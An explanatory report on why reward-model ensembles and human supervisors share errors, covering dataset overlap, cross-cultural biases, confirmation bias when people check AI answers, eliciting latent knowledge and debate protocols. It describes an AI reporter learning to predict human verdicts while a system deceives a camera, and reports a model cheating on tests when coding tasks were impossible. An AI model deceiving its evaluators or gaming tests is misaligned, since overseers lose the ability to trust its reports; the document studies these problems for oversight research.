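- The Tulu data has 270,000 pairs. The prompts came from a variety of sources, a wide range of language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4o chose between them. Any other dataset with GPT-4o's judgments has part of its label source in common with this one, even if no prompt appears in both.
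- Skywork has about 80,000 pairs, which its developers selected from existing preference datasets. A developer who pairs Skywork with one of those original datasets uses some of the same labels twice.
- HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference look like two datasets, but the second adds preferences to the ratings in the first.

It is even harder to tell what data a finished reward model learned from. Of the ten that Christian and colleagues examined, three have Skywork in their names and three belong to the GRM family, which comes from other developers. The GRM models in their comparison of training data were trained on a mixture of 632,000 preference pairs from open datasets, and then on Skywork's data. An ensemble of a Skywork model and one of these GRM models would have two developers and two training methods, but both members would have learned from Skywork's labels.

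A simple model shows how much such overlap matters. Suppose that a share s₁ of one dataset and a share s₂ of another come from a common source, and that the rest of each comes from a source of its own. Suppose also that the sources' biases are independent and equally large, and that each reward model learns the average bias of its dataset. The correlation between the two learned biases is then

$$\rho = \frac{s_1 s_2}{\sqrt{\left(s_1^2 + (1-s_1)^2\right)\left(s_2^2 + (1-s_2)^2\right)}}$$

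| Common source's share of dataset 1 | Common source's share of dataset 2 | Correlation between learned biases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.01 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.71 |

A small overlap between the datasets has little effect on the correlation between the reward models, but the correlation rises steeply once a common source supplies about half of each dataset. Removing duplicate pairs would lower the correlation only if the overlap consists of identical pairs. If GPT-4o labelled half of each dataset, both would still contain its biases even if they had no pairs in common.

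Developers can look for hidden overlap in the reward models' behaviour when the records are incomplete. Fein and colleagues scored 4,800 responses with each of five reward models, then correlated the scores with how much more predictable each response was to one language model than to a panel of others. A strong correlation means that the reward model favours text in that language model's style. If two supposedly separate reward models favour the same style, they may have learned from the same model's responses or judgments. They may also have inherited the preference from a common base model, so the check can suggest a shared source but can't identify it.

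### Relabelling the same pairs

The surest way to isolate the effect of the labels is to keep everything else the same. Two sources would label the same response pairs, and researchers would train one set of reward models on each source's labels, using the same several base models for both sets. Any difference between the sets beyond what a new random seed produces would come from the labels.

MultiPref already has most of what such an experiment needs, because experts and crowdworkers judged the same pairs. Its main weakness is its small size. It has about 10,000 pairs, fewer than the smallest sample Christian and colleagues used to train their reward models, and the base model still strongly influenced the reward models trained on that sample. An experiment with so little data might find that separate labels hardly matter, even if they would matter more in a larger dataset. A developer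 could instead have an AI judge relabel a large human dataset, which costs little but only compares human labels with AI labels.

Researchers could get a rough first answer without training anything. Christian and colleagues have published their Llama and Gemma reward models, trained on Skywork and on Unified Feedback. Scoring a few thousand gold-labelled pairs with these models would show how strongly errors correlate between models that share the base, the dataset or neither. Mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check would be the best test items, since their gold labels don't depend on the taste of any annotator or AI judge. Comparing models that share both base and dataset would require a second training run with a new seed, and the two datasets would still differ in their prompts and responses. Even so, the experiment would measure shared error, which none of the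 studies above does.

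## Mistakes that all human supervisors make

If two pools labelled the same pairs, as in the experiment just described, their reward models would differ wherever the labels did. But if both pools preferred the same wrong answer, every reward model would learn to prefer it, and the label source would appear to make no difference. Some of these shared mistakes come from similar recruitment or instructions, and a third pool might not repeat them. Others may come from habits of judgment common to people everywhere.

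### A part that no number of pools removes

To tell these causes apart, we can split the shared error again. Let h be the error that every human label source passes on and g_k the error specific to annotator pool k. The score from model j, trained on that pool, is then

$$r_{jk} = q + h + g_k + u_j$$

with q for true quality and u_j for the model's individual error, as before. If the errors are independent and a developer spreads J models evenly over K pools, the variance of the ensemble's error is

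$$\mathrm{Var}(R - q) = \mathrm{Var}(h) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{K} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Adding models shrinks the last term and adding pools shrinks the middle one, but neither changes Var(h), the variance of the human-wide part. The table uses invented variances of 0.2 for the human-wide part, 0.3 for the pool part and 0.5 for the individual part.

| Ensemble | Variance of its error | Expected disagreement | Error variance that the disagreement suggests |
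|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, one pool | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Five models, five pools | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Twenty models, twenty pools | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Very many models and pools | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

Using separate pools still helps a lot. Two models, each trained on a different pool, have an error variance of 0.60, the same as five models trained on one pool. But the variance never falls below 0.20, so the ensemble can do no better than five independent models, however many pools a developer hires.

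The human-wide part of the error causes no disagreement, because all members share it. With five pools, the error variance estimated from disagreement is 0.16, which omits the 0.20 that comes from mistakes all people make. With twenty pools, the ensemble is more accurate, but disagreement accounts for only a sixth of its error.

Under Afrin and Shihab's limit for best-of-n selection, the best of 64 responses could be overrated by an average of up to 2.2 points with one pool and up to 1.7 with five. With infinitely many pools, the limit would still be 1.3 points.

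### The same biases in 19 countries

No one knows how much of supervisors' error is shared by all humans, but psychologists have found biases that recur in very different populations. Some of the best evidence concerns choices between gambles. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that most people preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When they divided both probabilities by four, to 25% and 20%, most people preferred the chance of 4,000. This switch violates expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, describes several such patterns.

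Ruggeri et al. (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The results replicated for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 contrasts between questions, though most effects were smaller than in 1979.

Replication varied less between countries than between questions. In each country, between 69% and 94% of the effects replicated, whereas some questions replicated in every country and one replicated in only 15% of them. No demographic variable, such as gender, consistently predicted people's choices. This pattern resembles Eckhardt and Lee's model of programming teams, in which separate teams fail together because they find the same inputs hard. However, two thirds of the participants had a university education and their median age was 29, so the national samples were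 more alike than the national populations.

Choices between smaller gains now and larger gains later show a similar pattern. Ruggeri et al. studied 13,629 people in 61 countries and found consistent rates of five anomalies in these choices.

Other results are less uniform. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* cites a study of 53 nations which found that the effects prospect theory describes vary substantially in strength. Its own Italian participants, who answered during very uncertain periods, preferred sure options even where the classic pattern predicts a gamble. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* summarises earlier work as showing that people in many nations avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses, but to different degrees.

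Annotator pools can share a bias but differ in how strong it is. If three pools value 100 words of padding at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 points, reward models trained separately on each pool will disagree about padded answers because the strengths differ. The ensemble's average score will still include the shared bias of 0.8 points.

Participants in these studies answered questions about money, risk and disease, not about the quality of AI output. A dislike of uncertainty isn't necessarily a mistake. The studies make it plausible that preference labels contain errors common to all humans, but they don't show which errors occur or how large they are.

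### When research makes people trust a wrong answer

One experiment looked directly at people checking answers from an AI system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom for a task that took several weeks. Each person answered 48 questions with two options about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave the probability of each option three times:

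1. before seeing an answer from GPT-4
2. after reading GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"
3. after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking each answer.

People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without research would have scored 75%. The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence in those rose less.

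The participants' notes suggest this happened because many treated the lack of a contradiction as confirmation. One wrote of finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI was right. The suggestions may have added to the problem, since experts thought only 39% of those given for wrong answers would point a non-expert towards the right one.

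People can reasonably trust an answer more after looking for a problem and finding none. If research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, an answer that starts with a 75% chance of being right has an 81% chance after research finds no problem. But average confidence across all wrong answers, including the exposed ones, should fall from 75% to 57%. In the experiment it rose, so either people gave too much weight to weak support, or they had trusted GPT-4 too little before the research.

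A preliminary experiment makes the second explanation less likely. According to the extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), 192 people on Prolific each answered four questions after consulting GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, and the participants were right 71% of the time. Their estimated confidence in its original answer rose from 53% to 81%, more than its accuracy justified.

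Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people alone. On factual questions, the participants who were right had exchanged fewer messages with the model. Many may have answered when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right 75% of the time, this strategy gives 82.5% accuracy, but it catches none of the model's errors on the other 70%.

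Many annotators in an ensemble may all move towards the same wrong answer once they have seen it, even if they never meet. Recruiting them on different platforms would not stop this, but hiding the answer until they have formed a judgment might. The experiment doesn't show that the bias is universal, since all the participants lived in one country and none had to be an expert. Recchia and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the simple procedures they tested.

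### A model that predicts what people will say

Human mistakes are harder to remove if a model can learn to predict them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI controls the vault's defences and predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Developers want to know whether the diamond is really there, so they train an added part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions about it. The training labels come from people who watch the video.

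The reporter could learn either of two rules. A "direct translator" translates what the prediction model has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. The table applies both rules to three invented cases.

| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
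| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera | Safe | Gone | Safe |

Training penalises the direct translator in the third case, because its correct answer contradicts the label. If 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong in this way, the direct translator matches 9,900 labels and the human simulator matches all of them. Random misclicks would not favour the simulator, because nothing about the video predicts them.

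Removing every mistake from the training labels isn't enough. Training could still produce either rule, because the two then give the same answers throughout training and differ only later, when the AI system finds a way of deceiving the camera that people cannot detect.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into two theorems. It calls a system robustly capable if the system behaves optimally, by the standard it learned in training, however conditions change. If the evaluators make mistakes that a system can learn, every robustly capable system predicts the evaluators' verdicts instead of reporting what it believes. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such a predictor when the method depends only on behaviour and does not favour some robustly capable systems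 over others.

The assumptions are strong. No real model behaves optimally under every possible change, and a model with limited capacity may ignore rare mistakes because a simpler rule fits nearly all the labels. The second theorem also doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. Still, models do learn some human errors thoroughly. All 45 of Larson and Leach's classifiers classified a notice about a missing image as an advertisement, matching most of the human labels.

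Reward models are more exposed to this problem than the reporter is, because developers train them to predict annotators' choices. If five reward models trained on five separate pools of annotators fit their labels perfectly, they will all reproduce any mistake that all five pools make.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless recommend an ensemble of many reporters trained in different ways, partly on labels from people who might make different mistakes. They would treat an action as dangerous if any one reporter detects tampering. A reporter that has learned the wrong rule will probably give the same answer as a person, so an alarm that no person would have raised is informative even if the other reporters disagree.

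Suppose each of five reporters has an independent 20% chance of detecting a particular deception. At least one will detect it 67% of the time, but a majority will do so only 6% of the time. If each also has an independent 2% chance of raising a false alarm on a harmless action, at least one will do so on about 10% of harmless actions. Reporters with the same training data are unlikely to be this independent. Christiano and colleagues add that relying on a single alarm fails if developers train the reporters to raise alarms, or to disagree for the sake of it, because a lone alarm then means little.

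Another approach is to examine the reporter's internal activity. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals to test whether this activity helps a second model predict human behaviour. If it does, the reporter may contain a model of the people who labelled its data. But an honest reporter might also represent human beliefs, for example to choose words that people understand, so a positive result wouldn't prove that the reporter is dishonest.

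### More time, expertise and argument

People can correct some of their own mistakes if they have more time or knowledge. Domain experts had verified the answers to Recchia and colleagues' questions, so at least some people could have caught the errors that misled the freelancers. Discussion among eye specialists and repeated reviews of benchmark problems have also uncovered errors that earlier reviewers missed. The error that human supervisors have in common is therefore smaller among careful experts than among hurried annotators, at least on questions that experts can answer.

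Suppose experts share everyone else's bias at half the strength. Training a new ensemble on their labels would reduce the variance of the human-wide part from 0.20 to 0.05. An audit of the old ensemble by the same experts would reveal less than this improvement suggests. It would find only 0.05 of the 0.20, because the old ensemble differs from the experts' judgments by only half its bias.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether spending more time on each label helps once we account for having fewer labels. With five pools and the variances above, cutting the human-wide part to 0.05 would be worthwhile as long as the individual variance stayed below 1.25, two and a half times its original value. Experiments would have to show whether a few more minutes per label can achieve that cut.

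The same agenda proposes giving more weight to labels from confident people. This helps if people are less sure when they are wrong. Encouragingly, Recchia and colleagues' participants gained more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. But their research also made them more confident in some wrong answers, so those labels would have received more weight.

Another way to improve human judgment is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, one round of opposing arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. People who saw the arguments did better on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, but this result was exploratory. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a more favourable result for human judges, on questions about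 ten scientific and technological discoveries. Results for AI judges varied. Without one of the study's added conditions, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect better reviewer training, clearer interfaces and structured discussion to help, but doubt that they will be enough for the hardest judgments. One reason they give is that training an AI system for human approval leaves behind the errors that people are least likely to notice. A reviewer who catches 90% of ordinary mistakes may therefore catch far fewer of the mistakes in the system's finished work.

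### Tests, proofs and observed outcomes

Some checks do not depend on whether a person finds an answer convincing. A computer can run a program and compare the output with the required result. Proof-checking software can verify every step of a formal proof. Forecasters can compare a weather forecast with the weather that follows.

Observed outcomes have corrected mistakes that nearly all experts shared. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Asking more 19th-century physicists would not have corrected the mistake, because nearly all of them shared it.

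These checks can also measure how much of an ensemble's error comes from mistakes that all humans make. If a perfect check shows that the five-pool ensemble has an error variance of 0.36, and disagreement between its members accounts for 0.16, the remaining 0.20 comes from something all five members share. That could be human judgment or a common base model, so the developer would also need to vary the base model to distinguish the two.

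Training one member on such checks can reduce the ensemble's error more than adding another human pool. A sixth human pool would lower the error variance from 0.36 to 0.33. A new member with the same total variance but no error in common with the others would lower it to 0.26, if the developer gave its score about a quarter of the weight. An AI judge may still share errors with the human pools, because its training includes a great deal of human text, and Recchia and colleagues cite several studies that found confirmation bias in language models.

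Few questions have such a check. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where people can state what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where they can't. No program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful or how far an experiment's results apply to a different AI system. Outcomes can also arrive too late or be too expensive or dangerous to obtain. For example, nobody can safely learn whether a powerful AI system is dangerous by releasing it and waiting.

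Even a precise check can test the wrong thing. Suppose a developer tests a sorting program only by checking whether its output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, and it could even be formally proven that its output is in order. People decide what to test or prove, so their mistakes can return at that stage.

Models may also exploit the tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on tests 45% of the time when a coding task was impossible. They also mention AI-generated mathematical proofs that look convincing but are false. Proof-checking software would reject a false formal proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question.

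As with an expert audit, an error rate measured on checkable questions is direct evidence only about checkable questions. People may make fewer mistakes, or different ones, about arithmetic than about tact.

### Arguments that survive human error

For questions without an outside check, developers could try to reach safe conclusions despite human mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), also from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the relevant questions. In 2025, the institute proposed replacing this with the more explicit assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones.

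The proposal applies to debates that break a large claim into many smaller questions for people to answer. One AI system, the proponent, argues for the claim. The other, the critic, tries to refute it and may change the human answers to any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total. The proponent wins only if its argument still holds after these changes. With debaters of unlimited ability, the proponent can win exactly when some argument for the claim survives any such set of errors.

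Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so the critic can change ten answers. If an argument needs 20 human answers to be right, the critic can defeat it by changing one of them. But if the proponent has 11 arguments that share no questions, and each is enough to support the claim, the critic can defeat only ten and the claim survives. The proposal therefore requires independent lines of support within an argument, much as an ensemble needs members with independent errors.

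The critic couldn't list every answer it wants to change if there were billions of questions, so the institute suggests saving a copy of the critic at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, the judge asks this copy whether to reject the human answer, then resets it so that it can't adapt its choices during the debate. The judge also tests the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many human answers.

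One objection is that the critic may be too powerful. With a million questions instead of 1,000, an ε of 1% lets it change 10,000 answers instead of 10. A narrow claim may depend on only a few dozen questions, and the critic can reject all of them within that limit. The proponent then loses even if the claim is true and people would have judged every question correctly. The rule avoids false conclusions but also rejects many true ones.

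The fraction of questions that people get wrong depends on which questions we count. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally face, but a trained debater could steer the argument towards those questions. In the worst case, people would be wrong on every question in the debate. Developers can instead observe and count the questions that trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

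It is also unclear how to measure ε. Debate is meant for questions that have no reliable answer to compare human judgments with. One option is to have a larger team of experts spend much longer on a sample of the questions. Suppose ordinary judges are wrong on 5% of questions and the team repeats three fifths of those mistakes without adding any of its own. The comparison would put the error rate at 2%, and a debate designed to tolerate 2% would not be safe at 5%. Another option is to raise ε until debates stop producing useful conclusions and then lower it slightly. That finds the largest error rate the method can tolerate, which may be lower than people's actual error rate.

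Later theoretical work also depends on assumptions about human judgment. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) has a person accept a model's answer only after it passes a series of checks. Its guarantees require knowing, for each application, how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler debate protocol with stronger guarantees for problems whose answers don't change much when individual judgments change slightly. It also proves that no protocol can do better without further assumptions about the structure of human judgments.
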